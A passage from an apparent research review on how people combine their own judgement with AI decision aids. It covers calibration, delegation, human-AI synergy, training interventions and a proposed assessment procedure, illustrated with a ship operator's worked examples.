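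When people and the AI disagreed, choosing the more confident answer was correct more often than people's own final answers. The size of the advantage is unclear because the article gives two figures for this rule with the more informative AI, 64.3% and 75.0%, compared with 60.2% for people's final answers. With the less informative AI, the rule was correct 70.5% of the time, which the researchers compare with the 75.0% figure.

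People's own revisions also depended on the AI's resolution. With the informative AI, they changed wrong answers to right ones more often (43% versus 28%) and right answers to wrong ones less often (11% versus 26%). The article describes these as percentages of all changes, but the two figures for each AI add up to only 54%. They should add up to 100%, because with only two robots to choose from, every change must be either from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

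The researchers conclude that pairing people with an AI whose confidence is uninformative hurts performance, but their evidence is weak. In a further analysis with simulated pairs, the better member did slightly better than the rule, and chance could easily produce a difference that small (*t* = −1.15).

This AI was also unusually easy to combine with a person. Its ratings came from people, so a 4 from the AI meant roughly the same as a 4 from a participant, whereas a real aid might report 99% confidence far too often. Participants also had no reason to exaggerate their confidence, because the rule didn't take decisions away from them during the task. When Fügener and colleagues let a computer delegate images according to people's certainty, people seem to have inflated their ratings to keep the images for themselves.

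### Why a less accurate aid can be more useful

Working out each party's chance of being right and following the party with the higher chance is a better rule than comparing raw confidence. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) calculate how well an ideal person would apply this rule with different aids.

In their model, the aid is right with probability *θ*. Its confidence, converted to log odds, follows one bell curve when it is right and a lower one of equal width when it is wrong. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is *d*, and the type 2 area is Φ(*d*/√2). In the simplest version, the person has the same probability *h* of being right on every case, and knows it. She follows the aid whenever its confidence implies that it is at least as likely to be right as she is. This gives

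joint accuracy = *h*[*θ*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *θ*)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *θ*[1 − Φ(*r*)]

*r* = (logit *h* − logit *θ*)/*d* − *d*/2

where logit *y* is the log odds, ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)). The expression in the first square brackets is the share of cases she decides herself, and she gets a fraction *h* of them right. The last term is the share on which she follows the aid and it is right.

Suppose the operator is right on 70% of contacts and can work with one of two aids.

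| | Aid 1 | Aid 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aid's accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| *d* | 0.5 | 2 |
| Type 2 area | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Contacts she decides herself, out of 100 | 11 | 36 |
| Right among those | 8 | 25 |
| Right among those where she follows the aid | 73 | 59 |
| Joint score | 81 | 84 |

Aid 2 makes ten more errors than Aid 1, but its confidence is low for most of them, and she gets most of those contacts right. With Aid 1, she rarely has a reason to decide for herself.

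A less accurate aid can be the better choice only if the person is accurate enough to benefit from knowing when its confidence is low. In this example, the two aids are equally useful to someone who is right on about 57% of contacts. Someone who was right on only 30%, which is possible when there are many classes, would score 80 with Aid 1 and 73 with Aid 2. A person who is almost always wrong should follow the aid every time, so their joint accuracy equals the aid's.

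The model also assumes that the person is as accurate on the cases the aid is unsure about as on the rest. If the operator got only 60% of those 36 contacts right, her score with Aid 2 would fall to about 81, hardly better than if she always followed Aid 1.

Li and Steyvers tested the idea with 110 people, each randomly assigned to one of five simulated AIs. Participants watched three-second animations of falling dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise. They learned the right answer after each of the 100 trials.

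| AI's accuracy | AI's type 2 area | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The AI with 55% accuracy helped people significantly more than each of the first three AIs, which were right 66% of the time. People used its confidence well. If they had followed it only on the trials it got right, and had been right on 57% of the rest by themselves, they would have scored about 81% (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57).

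But an area of 0.99 means that the AI's confidence almost perfectly separates its correct answers from its errors, which is rare in real systems. An area of 0.76 added only two points compared with uninformative confidence. Designers may also rarely have to choose between accuracy and resolution. Among the older language models that Li and Steyvers examined, the two correlated at 0.84 on a reading comprehension test, so the more accurate models usually had better resolution too.

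The person's resolution matters as well. In Li and Steyvers's second article, *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a computer combined people's image classifications with those of 20 AI models, always following whichever was more likely to be right at its stated confidence. Joint accuracy rose with both parties' resolution. If the regression coefficients are unstandardised, the joint score was about 0.7 points higher when the AI's area was 0.1 higher, and about 0.6 points higher when the person's was. The increase for the AI was about half of what the theory predicted. People who combine the judgements themselves also seem to benefit from self-knowledge. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants' metacognitive skills predicted how close they came to the best possible use of advice.

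### Showing people the aid's confidence

Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, argue that AI systems should report their metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They point out that people often trust an AI more when it reports high confidence, even if its answers are inaccurate. Knowing its sensitivity would help people decide how much weight to give it. The paper proposes a framework for testing this argument, but doesn't show that people would use the measure well. Trinh, Pham and colleagues, in *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*, propose meta-*d*′ as such a measure for AI models.

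The area under the type 2 ROC curve would be most useful to someone choosing an aid. An operator deciding about one contact needs to know how likely the aid is to be right about that contact. If the displayed confidence is well calibrated, it already gives her that probability, and the area adds nothing. If the display is poorly calibrated, a low area would at least be a reason to ignore it.

People may also guess at an aid's confidence when they can't see it. In the experiments in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, people attributed too much confidence to AI systems, partly because of prior beliefs and the speed of the answers. One of the experiments suggests that telling people the system's overall accuracy can prevent this.

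*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) provides the clearest evidence against expecting much from confidence displays. In the study, 131 students chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, it also displayed whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students had learned that highly confident recommendations were right 90% of the time and somewhat confident ones 60%, which matched the aid's actual accuracy.

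| | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown | 88% | 73% | 1.99 |
| Confidence shown | 89% | 72% | 1.98 |
| Confidence shown, "highly confident" | 91% | 64% | 1.80 |
| Confidence shown, "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% | 1.87 |

Students noticed the display and used it. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more of its advice, whether right or wrong. But they were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the two effects cancelled each other out because the aid was highly confident on half of the missions and somewhat confident on the other half.

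They also compare their results with an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots who saw an aid's confidence were less likely to follow its wrong advice about icing. That aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so pilots could do well by rejecting all its low-confidence advice. In the vehicle study, even low-confidence advice was right more often than wrong, and people couldn't tell from the display which of it to reject.

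Students also had little to gain from the display. The aid's type 2 area was 0.70, lower than the 0.76 in Li and Steyvers's experiment, where the gain was only two points. Students were already more accurate than the aid, getting about 83% of practice missions right without it.

A signal detection model can roughly estimate the largest possible benefit. Suppose an ideal student could tell the better vehicle from the worse with a *d*′ of 2. If she knew only that the advice was right 75% of the time, she would choose correctly on 87% of missions. Knowing whether each recommendation was 90% or 60% reliable would raise this to 89% and increase her *d*′ by about 0.17. The difference in *d*′ between groups of this size has a standard error of about 0.15, so the experiment would probably have failed to detect the benefit even if every student had used the display perfectly.

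They made too little use of it, though. Their criterion for accepting advice moved by 0.30 standard deviations between the two levels of confidence, while the ideal student's would have moved by about 0.90. Similarly, earlier studies found that people shift towards advice in the right direction but not far enough. Displayed confidence may also change people's confidence in themselves, as the income-prediction experiment suggested, which would make the two harder to compare.

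### When self-knowledge stops helping

The operator in the 100-contact example scores 81 by keeping the 60 contacts she is sure about and handing the rest to an aid that is right 75% of the time. If the aid were right on 90% of all contacts, the same policy would score 87 (51 + 36), three fewer than the 90 she would score by handing over everything.

When she can't see the aid's answer or confidence, her self-knowledge adds something only if there is a level of confidence at which she is more accurate than the aid is on the same cases. Compared with handing over everything, the most she can gain is

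gain = Σ *w*ⱼ max(0, *p*ⱼ − *a*ⱼ)

where *w*ⱼ is the share of cases at confidence level *j*, *p*ⱼ is her accuracy on them and *a*ⱼ is the aid's. With the 75% aid, the gain is 0.6 × (0.85 − 0.75) = 0.06, or six contacts. With any aid that is right on more than 85% of contacts of both kinds, it is zero. An aid that is right on less than 47.5% of both kinds would also make her self-knowledge useless for delegation, because she should then keep everything.

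Overlapping errors can change the result completely, because *a*ⱼ is the aid's accuracy on those particular contacts and not its overall accuracy.

| Aid | Right on the 60 she is sure about | Right on the other 40 | Score if she keeps the 60 | Score if she hands over everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% accurate, equally good on both | 45 | 30 | 81 | 75 |
| 75% accurate, finds the same contacts hard | 54 | 21 | 72 | 75 |
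| 90% accurate, equally good on both | 54 | 36 | 87 | 90 |
| 90% accurate, errs only where she is sure | 50 | 40 | 91 | 90 |

In the second row, the aid is better than she is on both groups, so she can't improve on it by keeping either group. In the last row, she improves slightly on a very accurate aid because all its errors fall where she is strong. Li and Steyvers cite a similar result by Steyvers and colleagues (2022), who showed that a person and an AI together can outperform the better of the two only if the gap in their accuracy is within a certain range. That range depends on how closely their confidence scores correlate.

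Finer self-knowledge would help her add to the accuracy of a better aid. Suppose she was certain about 20 of the 60 contacts she is sure about, and was always right about those 20. If she decided only these and gave the other 80 to an aid that was right on 90% of contacts of every kind, they would get 20 + 72 = 92 right, compared with 90 for the aid alone. When the aid is very accurate, her reliability at her highest level of confidence therefore matters most, and the type 2 area doesn't isolate it.

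She can also improve the joint score by using the aid's confidence. If the 90% aid had a *d* of 2, Li and Steyvers's formula gives a joint score of 93, even if she couldn't tell which contacts she was getting wrong. She would decide only the 10 or 11 contacts on which the aid's chance of being right fell below 70%. She would need to know her general accuracy and what the aid's confidence meant, and her errors would have to be independent of the aid's.

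### Do people and AI do better together?

Researchers use "synergy" for a joint result that is better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive conditions for it in decisions with two possible answers. If people never depart from an answer on which they and the AI agree, there is synergy exactly when two things are true:

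- When people overrule the AI, it is wrong more often than right.
- When people give up their own answer for the AI's, their own is wrong more often than right.

If the AI is more accurate than the person, the first condition is enough, because a result that beats the AI must also beat the person.

These conditions mostly restate the definition of synergy as a count of errors corrected and errors introduced, but the count helps show why 85% accuracy can be too low. When the operator keeps her own answers on the 60 contacts she is sure about, she is right on 51 and wrong on 9. An aid with 75% accuracy would have got 12.75 of the 51 wrong and 6.75 of the 9 right, so keeping her answers gains six contacts. With a 90% accurate aid, keeping them corrects 5.1 errors and introduces 8.1, a net loss of three contacts.

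Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven medical datasets, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column comes from the counts they report.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Kept own answer when the AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 87% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 68% |
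| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 70% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 74% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 73% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 47% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 56% |

Synergy appeared in the three comparisons where the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, but in none of the four where the AI was more accurate. The researchers call the second pattern a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

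Their data suggest instead that clinicians switched to the AI's answer too rarely in the four sets without synergy. They kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, although the AI was usually right. They had some ability to tell when to switch, since they switched in 16% to 41% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 9% to 15% when it was wrong. The researchers link successful correction to metacognitive sensitivity, but their analysis includes no confidence ratings, so it can't separate failures of knowledge from failures of control.

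The large gain on spinal X-rays is also uncertain. The study used only 12 images. Clinicians sometimes changed their answer even when it matched the AI's, so some of the gain may come from taking a second look.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale, in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Effects are in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), and positive values mean that people with AI did better than the comparison.

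| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 |
| With the better of the two | −0.23 |
| With the better of the two, when people were more accurate | +0.46 |
| With the better of the two, when AI was more accurate | −0.54 |

Neither displaying the AI's confidence nor providing explanations made a significant difference. When people chose among options, combining human and AI had an average effect of −0.27 compared with the better of the two alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was +0.19, although this could be due to chance.

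Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. In one set of experiments they cite, an AI was right 73% of the time at both spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying birds. Working alone, people got 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds right. With the AI, they got 69% of the reviews right, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90% of the birds right, which was better than either alone.

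Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Someone who ignores advice completely loses no accuracy if she is the better judge, but if the AI is better, she loses the whole difference between them, which grows as the AI improves. This can't explain the gain on birds, where people must have followed the AI selectively.

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 articles behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people were told the right answers. The average effect of combining human and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. The difference is uncertain (95% credible interval −0.01 to 0.69), and no experiment varied feedback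 directly, so other features of the experiments could explain it.

AI has become much more accurate since the experiments in the meta-analysis. On tasks where it now outperforms people, the relevant average is the loss of 0.54 rather than the gain of 0.46, unless people have also learned to follow it more often. The overall figure of −0.23 isn't a good forecast for current systems because it depends on how many of the experiments used an AI that was more accurate than people. People may still do much better with the AI than alone, as they did by 0.74 on average when the AI was more accurate. But to improve on an aid that is right 97% of the time on every kind of contact, the operator would need to find some contacts on which she was right more often than that, or have an aid that flagged which of its answers to doubt.

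## Can training or design improve knowledge, control or both?

Some training and design changes raise joint accuracy, but few experiments show that better metacognitive knowledge or control was the reason. People who get feedback on their confidence also get practice at the task, and people who learn more about a case may solve it better themselves. For the ship's operator whose aid is right 75% of the time, better control alone could raise her score from 73.5 to 81. To score above 81 with the same aid, she would need better knowledge of her own errors or more skill.

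### A tutorial for people who overrate themselves

People who overestimate themselves have a reason to ignore good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether a tutorial could correct this overestimation. For each multiple-choice logic question, the 249 participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer, and could then revise their own. They did six questions, then four, then another six. For half of the participants, the middle four were a tutorial that showed the right answer and explained any mistake. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six.

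After each batch of six questions, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right, so they were judging the joint result, not their unaided ability. In the first batch, 101 participants overestimated their score. They switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements and got 45% of questions right, compared with 53% and 61% among people whose estimates were exactly right.

He and colleagues conclude that overestimating oneself leads to under-reliance on AI. The causation could also run the other way, because ignoring a more accurate AI lowers a person's score, and anyone who scores below their own estimate counts as overestimating. Luck also affects whether an estimate matches the score. Someone who gets 57% of such questions right in the long run, and sensibly estimates three out of six every time, would be exactly right in only about 29% of batches.

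The researchers then followed the people who had misjudged their first score and received the tutorial.

| | Overestimated at first (50 people) | Underestimated at first (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 46%, then 51% | 73%, then 55% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 31%, then 36% | 47%, then 48% |
| Relative AI reliance | 24%, then 36% | 68%, then 45% |
| Relative self-reliance | 29%, then 52% | 72%, then 30% |

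The tutorial seems to have improved self-assessment, since the average gap between estimated and actual scores fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. It also seems to have helped overestimators a little, though not significantly by the researchers' strict threshold, and harmed underestimators. The researchers suggest that underestimators came to feel superior to the AI, or lost trust in it after seeing its mistakes.

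Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern without any effect of the tutorial. The two groups differed partly because of their luck in the first batch, and both then moved towards the overall average of 57%. The researchers also left out people whose estimates were exactly right, so everyone in this analysis started with a gap of at least one question. They didn't check whether the gap shrank as much among people who had no tutorial.

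The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more trustworthy, and it shows no clear benefit. In the second batch, people with and without the tutorial did not differ significantly in accuracy (*p* = 0.12) or in how often they switched to the AI's answer (*p* = 0.05, with a significance threshold of 0.0125).

Among people who overestimated their scores, the change in self-assessment (estimated score minus actual score) correlated at −0.77 with the change in accuracy. The researchers infer that better calibration accounted for 59% of the improvement. But part of the correlation comes from how self-assessment is defined, because a higher actual score lowers the difference even if the person's estimate doesn't change.

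### Feedback on confidence

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to correct people's confidence in individual answers. Participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, as in the study by Li and colleagues. The researchers measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, ignoring their direction and weighting each gap by the number of answers at that level. For the operator, it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.08.

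In one study, 241 people worked without AI, either in a control group or with one of three methods:

- **Thinking of the opposite:** before rating their confidence, people named facts that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
- **Betting:** people could stake up to 10 coins on each answer, with 200 coins worth a dollar.
- **Feedback:** people first made 20 extra predictions. After each one they saw the right answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and at the end they saw a summary of their confidence and accuracy.

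Feedback and thinking of the opposite both lowered calibration error compared with the control group, but betting didn't. All three methods raised accuracy. People found thinking of the opposite the most demanding. The control group was the worst calibrated, yet its members rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the feedback and thinking-of-the-opposite groups rated theirs.

In the next study, 117 people made 20 predictions with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. About half had received the feedback beforehand, and it again improved calibration. It didn't change how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. But when those who had received it disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the answer held with more confidence, whether their own or the AI's. They made fewer wrong decisions when the AI was right, but not when it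 was wrong, and their final accuracy was higher.

Better calibration may not have caused the improvement in accuracy. People who had received feedback were already right on 78% of cases before they saw the AI's answers, and the AI did not significantly improve on that. They had made 20 extra predictions and seen the right answers, so they may have just learned the task. A better comparison group would have made the same 20 predictions and seen the right answers, but received no feedback on confidence. The feedback did not change accuracy after an initial disagreement, which depends less on people's unaided skill.

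The feedback also increased errors when the AI's confidence was misleading, meaning low when the AI was right or high when it was wrong. Even a well-calibrated AI's confidence is often misleading in this sense. The researchers selected ten cases with an average AI confidence of 60%, of which the AI got six right, and ten with an average of 90%, of which it got nine right. Its confidence was therefore misleading on seven of the 20 cases (six right answers with low confidence and one wrong answer with high confidence).

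*Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) used nearly the same feedback on the same task and found no benefit when people then worked alone. In the first study, 116 of 128 people were overconfident by more than five percentage points, and only one was underconfident by that much. In the second, 159 people made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without it. For the last 20, one group worked alone, another answered before seeing an AI's answer, and a third received "personalised" help based on their confidence and accuracy in the feedback phase.

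| | No AI | Own answer first, then AI | Personalised AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy during feedback | 62.3% | 62.9% | 60.7% |
| Accuracy afterwards | 60.4% | 70.3% | 67.1% |
| Calibration error during feedback | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Calibration error afterwards | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Overconfident people, out of 53 | 42, then 44 | 49, then 25 | 49, then 34 |
| Gave the AI's answer when it was right | | 89% | 82% |
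| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | | 86% | 76% |

(The last two rows cover only people who had been overconfident during the feedback.)

The no-AI group became neither more accurate nor better calibrated. Feedback may still have helped, because every group received it and the first 20 predictions may already have benefited from it. The cases also differed from those in the study by Ma and colleagues. Most people in the underlying dataset earned less than $50,000, and Ma and colleagues tried to keep their cases representative, so participants could have learned from feedback to answer "less" more often. Cau and Spano used equal numbers of higher and lower earners, so doing so would not have helped.

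Calibration did improve in the group that answered first and then saw the AI's answer, but probably because people copied the AI. Their calibration error fell from 0.16 before they saw its answers to 0.09 afterwards. The researchers had chosen cases on which the AI's confidence closely matched its accuracy, so anyone who copied both its answers and its confidence would have scored close to 0 without any self-knowledge. Even a perfectly calibrated person working alone would be unlikely to score that low with only 20 answers. If she gave four answers at each of five confidence levels from 55% to 95%, chance alone would produce an average error of about 0.16.

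People relied heavily on the AI but were barely selective, giving its answer almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Their final accuracy was below the 75% they would have reached by always following it. The personalised help did no better, and it varied little between people. Of the 53 people in that group, 46 qualified for the same treatment, which showed them the AI's answer immediately when its confidence was high and after their own answer when its confidence was low.

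Even when feedback improves calibration, it can make delegation worse. Suppose the operator learns that she is overconfident and starts to doubt 20 of the 60 contacts she used to be sure about, chosen roughly at random. She is now right on 85% of the 40 contacts she is sure about and 60% of the 60 she is unsure about. Her calibration error falls from 0.08 to 0.02. But if she hands over all 60 unsure contacts to the 75% aid, she scores 34 + 45 = 79, compared with 81 before. Although she is better calibrated, she has lost some resolution and now uses the aid too much.

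Neither experiment on confidence feedback reports whether resolution improved. Explanations lowered overconfidence among estate agents and finance workers, but it is similarly unclear whether they improved resolution.

### Thinking style

Cau and Spano also asked whether people's thinking style affects how they respond. They measured need for cognition (a liking for effortful thought) and actively open-minded thinking (a readiness to consider evidence against one's own view). In the first study, neither was related to accuracy or calibration.

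In the second study, people with a high need for cognition estimated their own accuracy about 7 percentage points higher than others did, but they were no more accurate. More open-minded people were about 4 points more accurate across both phases. They also agreed with the AI more often, rejected less of its correct advice and may also have accepted more of its wrong advice (*p* = 0.053). Yet they felt more autonomous, with an average rating of 6.2 out of 7 compared with 5.1 for others, so people's sense of autonomy is a poor measure of how independently they decide.

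These are correlations, so they don't show that training people to think more open-mindedly would help. Cau and Spano also cite an experiment by Martin and Mandel that compared two kinds of calibration training. Neither reduced overconfidence, although more open-minded people were better calibrated throughout.

### Practice at using an aid

Other interventions try to change what people do with the knowledge they have. The enforced delegation rule in the image experiments did this by removing people's choice. *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025) tested a temporary restriction. Participants gathered evidence about ship movements with help from a machine-learning aid. At first they had to gather a lot of evidence and use the aid, but later they chose how much evidence to gather and when to use the aid.

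The training was meant to correct two failures of control, since operators often stop gathering evidence too early and use optional aids badly. Once participants were free to choose, they gathered less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but they performed better than on trials without the aid.

A comparison with unaided trials can't separate the effect of the training from the benefit of having an aid. Separating them would take a second group that had the same aid but could choose from the start whether to use it. Using the aid less than training required isn't necessarily a failure. If the operator had to use a 75% aid for every contact during training and later used it only for contacts she was unsure about, her score would rise from 75% to 81%. Testing whether Patton and colleagues' participants became selective in this way would require knowing how confident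 they were on trials where they used the aid and on trials where they didn't.

Feedback can also change reliance without changing attitudes, as it did for the students who followed the better alarm system more without trusting it more.

Designers can also try to make people think before they accept advice. In an experiment that He and colleagues describe, Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this: people had to request the advice, answer first, or wait before seeing it. These methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But answering first didn't make people selective in Cau and Spano's study, where they still ended up with the AI's answer in 86% of the cases the AI got wrong.

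### Information before delegation

To compare *p*(self) with *p*(aid), an operator needs some idea of both. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people information relevant to each. Their 240 participants did the income task and could delegate each case to an AI. One group got no extra information. Another saw how income was distributed in the data, such as the share of people in an occupation who earned more than $50,000. A third saw how accurate the AI was for people with a given attribute, and the fourth saw both.

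Information about the data led people to delegate less, and information about the AI led them to delegate more. Joint performance improved significantly only in the group that saw both. The researchers had worried that extra information might overload people, but the group with the most information did best. (A significant gain in one group and non-significant ones in the others doesn't prove that both kinds are needed, because the gains themselves may not differ reliably.)

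The changes in delegation are consistent with people comparing themselves with the AI. Knowing how income is distributed should make them better at the task, or at least more confident, while knowing the AI's strengths gives them reasons to use it. In a mediation analysis, people's beliefs about how capable the AI was and how difficult the cases were accounted for part of the gain from seeing both kinds of information. People also delegated more of the cases they found difficult, which suggests they were somewhat sensitive to their own doubts.

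However, the information about the data could have improved joint accuracy without improving delegation. Someone who learns that few people in an occupation earn more than $50,000 can use that fact to answer the cases she keeps. To separate the two effects, researchers could also ask people to answer the cases they delegate, as von Zahn and colleagues did with apartment prices. The researchers could then calculate how much of the gain came from better answers and how much from better choices about what to delegate.

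More general lessons about AI may help too. In an experiment by Pinski and colleagues, cited by Spitzer and colleagues, teaching people how AI models work improved their joint performance when they could delegate. In one by Chiang and Yin, cited by He and colleagues, a short session on how a model's performance can differ between kinds of data reduced over-reliance on the model when the data were unlike its training data. Both interventions improve knowledge of the aid, but they would do little for an operator whose main problem is that she can't tell which contacts she is getting wrong.

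### Prompts to plan the work

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* tested a design that supports planning before people hand work to an AI. The 297 participants wrote two briefs, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid work for a client. Everyone used a chat with GPT-5.3 beside an editable document. For the first brief, about half also had two panels. After a participant's initial request, the first panel showed questions about the message, the reader, the desired outcome, the main objective and the scope. The second offered ways to analyse the problem, structure the brief and deal with critical considerations. The AI generated the options to suit each request. For the second brief, everyone used the plain chat.

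| | First brief, panels | First brief, plain chat | Second brief, had used panels | Second brief, never used panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 27.8 | 16.4 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Mental load (1–10) | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Recalled the topic three days later | 65% | 46% | 54% | 38% |

The panels improved the first brief slightly (*g* = 0.29), and people who had used them also wrote slightly better second briefs (*g* = 0.21). These effects are based on ratings by GPT-5.4, which scored each brief from 1 to 4 on seven criteria. The average advantages were 0.09 and 0.07 points. When human raters scored 107 of the briefs, the advantages were larger, at about 0.44 and 0.43 points. But the human raters saw the original formatting, and briefs written with the panels had more headings, which may have raised their scores.

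The panels also took time. The quality advantage remained after statistical adjustment for that time, but giving the plain-chat group an extra 11 minutes to plan would have been a stronger test.

On the second brief, people who had used the panels wrote prompts with clearer goals and more defined steps, averaging 14.4 out of 39 compared with 11.1 for those who hadn't. The researchers gave zero to anyone who had largely pasted in the task description, as 37% of panel users and 44% of the others did. Among people who wrote their own prompts, the averages work out at about 22.8 and 19.7, so most of the difference came from better prompts rather than less pasting.

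People who used the panels got better results but rated the AI as less helpful, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and felt less in control. Some said that they had to specify everything at the start. If the panels were optional, many people might not use them. The researchers suggest spreading the questions over the writing process and making their benefits easier to see.

"Metacognitive" has a broader meaning in this experiment than in most research on joint decisions. Setting goals and dividing up a task are forms of control, but the study didn't measure how sure people were of the content, or whether they noticed when the AI was wrong. The panels clearly changed people's answers to only one of 13 questions about their own planning and writing habits, the one about breaking the task into smaller steps. The panels may help people tell an AI what to do without helping them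 judge whether it did it correctly.

### Do the gains last or transfer?

The longest follow-up in these studies was three days, and it tested whether people remembered the topic of a brief, not how well they made decisions. Only 159 people completed it, about half of those invited. The effect is also very uncertain. For the first brief, the panels multiplied the odds of recalling the topic by an estimated 5.1 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 21).

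The best evidence of transfer comes from the second brief, which people wrote on a new topic and without the panels, although the session, the AI and the kind of task were the same. Ma and colleagues also tested people in the same session, using new cases after the feedback ended, and found better calibration and accuracy. Cau and Spano did not find these improvements when people worked without AI. None of the studies tested people's decisions on a later day, on a different kind of task or with an aid that had different strengths.

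Replacing the aid matters because knowledge and control should transfer differently. If the operator learns to recognise her own errors, that knowledge is useful with any aid that does better than she does on the contacts she doubts. If she only learns to hand over whatever she is unsure about, the habit could lead to worse results with a different aid. With an aid that is right on 40% of contacts of every kind, she would get 51 right herself and the aid would get 16, for a total of 67, which is worse than the 70 she gets alone. With a 90% aid, she would do better to hand over everything. The experiment by Biswas and colleagues suggests that people would adjust to a new aid too slowly.

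## How can a human–automation pair be assessed for both?

To assess both knowledge and control, a researcher needs to know, for every case, the person's own answer, how sure they were of it, what they chose to do with the case, and the aid's answer. Most studies and test frameworks leave out at least one of these.

### The procedure

1. Have the ship's operator classify every contact and estimate the probability that she is right, before she sees the aid's answer. The classifications show which contacts she would get wrong, and the probabilities show whether she knows. She has to classify the contacts she hands over too. Otherwise the record covers only those she kept, which are probably the easier ones.
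2. Ask how likely she thinks the aid is to be right, either on each contact or on each kind of contact. If she keeps a contact she doubts, she may believe that the aid would do worse. Without her estimate, this would look like poor control.
3. Let her keep each contact, check it or hand it over, after telling her what each choice costs and what a right answer earns. Her choices are the direct evidence of control, but only if the assessor knows what she stood to gain.
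4. Record the aid's answer on every contact, including those she keeps. This shows what she would have gained or lost by choosing differently, and whether the aid makes the same mistakes as she does.
5. Calculate knowledge from her confidence and her accuracy (calibration and resolution), and control from her confidence and her choices (control sensitivity and the threshold at which she hands over). Then divide the shortfall in the joint score into knowledge loss and control loss.
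6. Compare the joint score with her score alone, the aid's score alone and the best score that perfect allocation would allow. A joint score can look respectable even when the aid would have done better by itself.

The record for four contacts might look like this, if the aid is really right 75% of the time:

| Contact | Truth | Her answer | Her confidence | Her estimate for the aid | Her choice | Aid's answer |
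|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Threat | Harmless | 55% | 75% | Hands over | Threat |
| B | Harmless | Harmless | 60% | 75% | Keeps | Threat |
| C | Threat | Harmless | 95% | 75% | Keeps | Threat |
| D | Harmless | Threat | 60% | 50% | Keeps | Harmless |

On contact A, her answer was wrong, but she doubted it and acted on her doubt. On contact B, her answer was right, but keeping it counts against her control because she thought the aid was more likely to be right. On contact C, she followed her confidence, which was misplaced. On contact D, her choice also fitted her estimates, but she had underrated the aid. Even a perfectly calibrated person is wrong on one in 20 of the answers she is 95% sure about, so the assessor needs to look across many contacts to see which kind of mistake recurs.

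Letting her check some contacts also tests her control, provided that she can't check them all. Suppose she has time to check 20 and gets 90% of those right. If she checks 20 of the 40 she is unsure about, hands the other 20 to the automation and keeps the 60 she is sure about, the joint score is 18 + 15 + 51 = 84. If she instead checks 20 she is sure about, hands over all 40 unsure ones and keeps the remaining 40, the score is 18 + 30 + 34 = 82.

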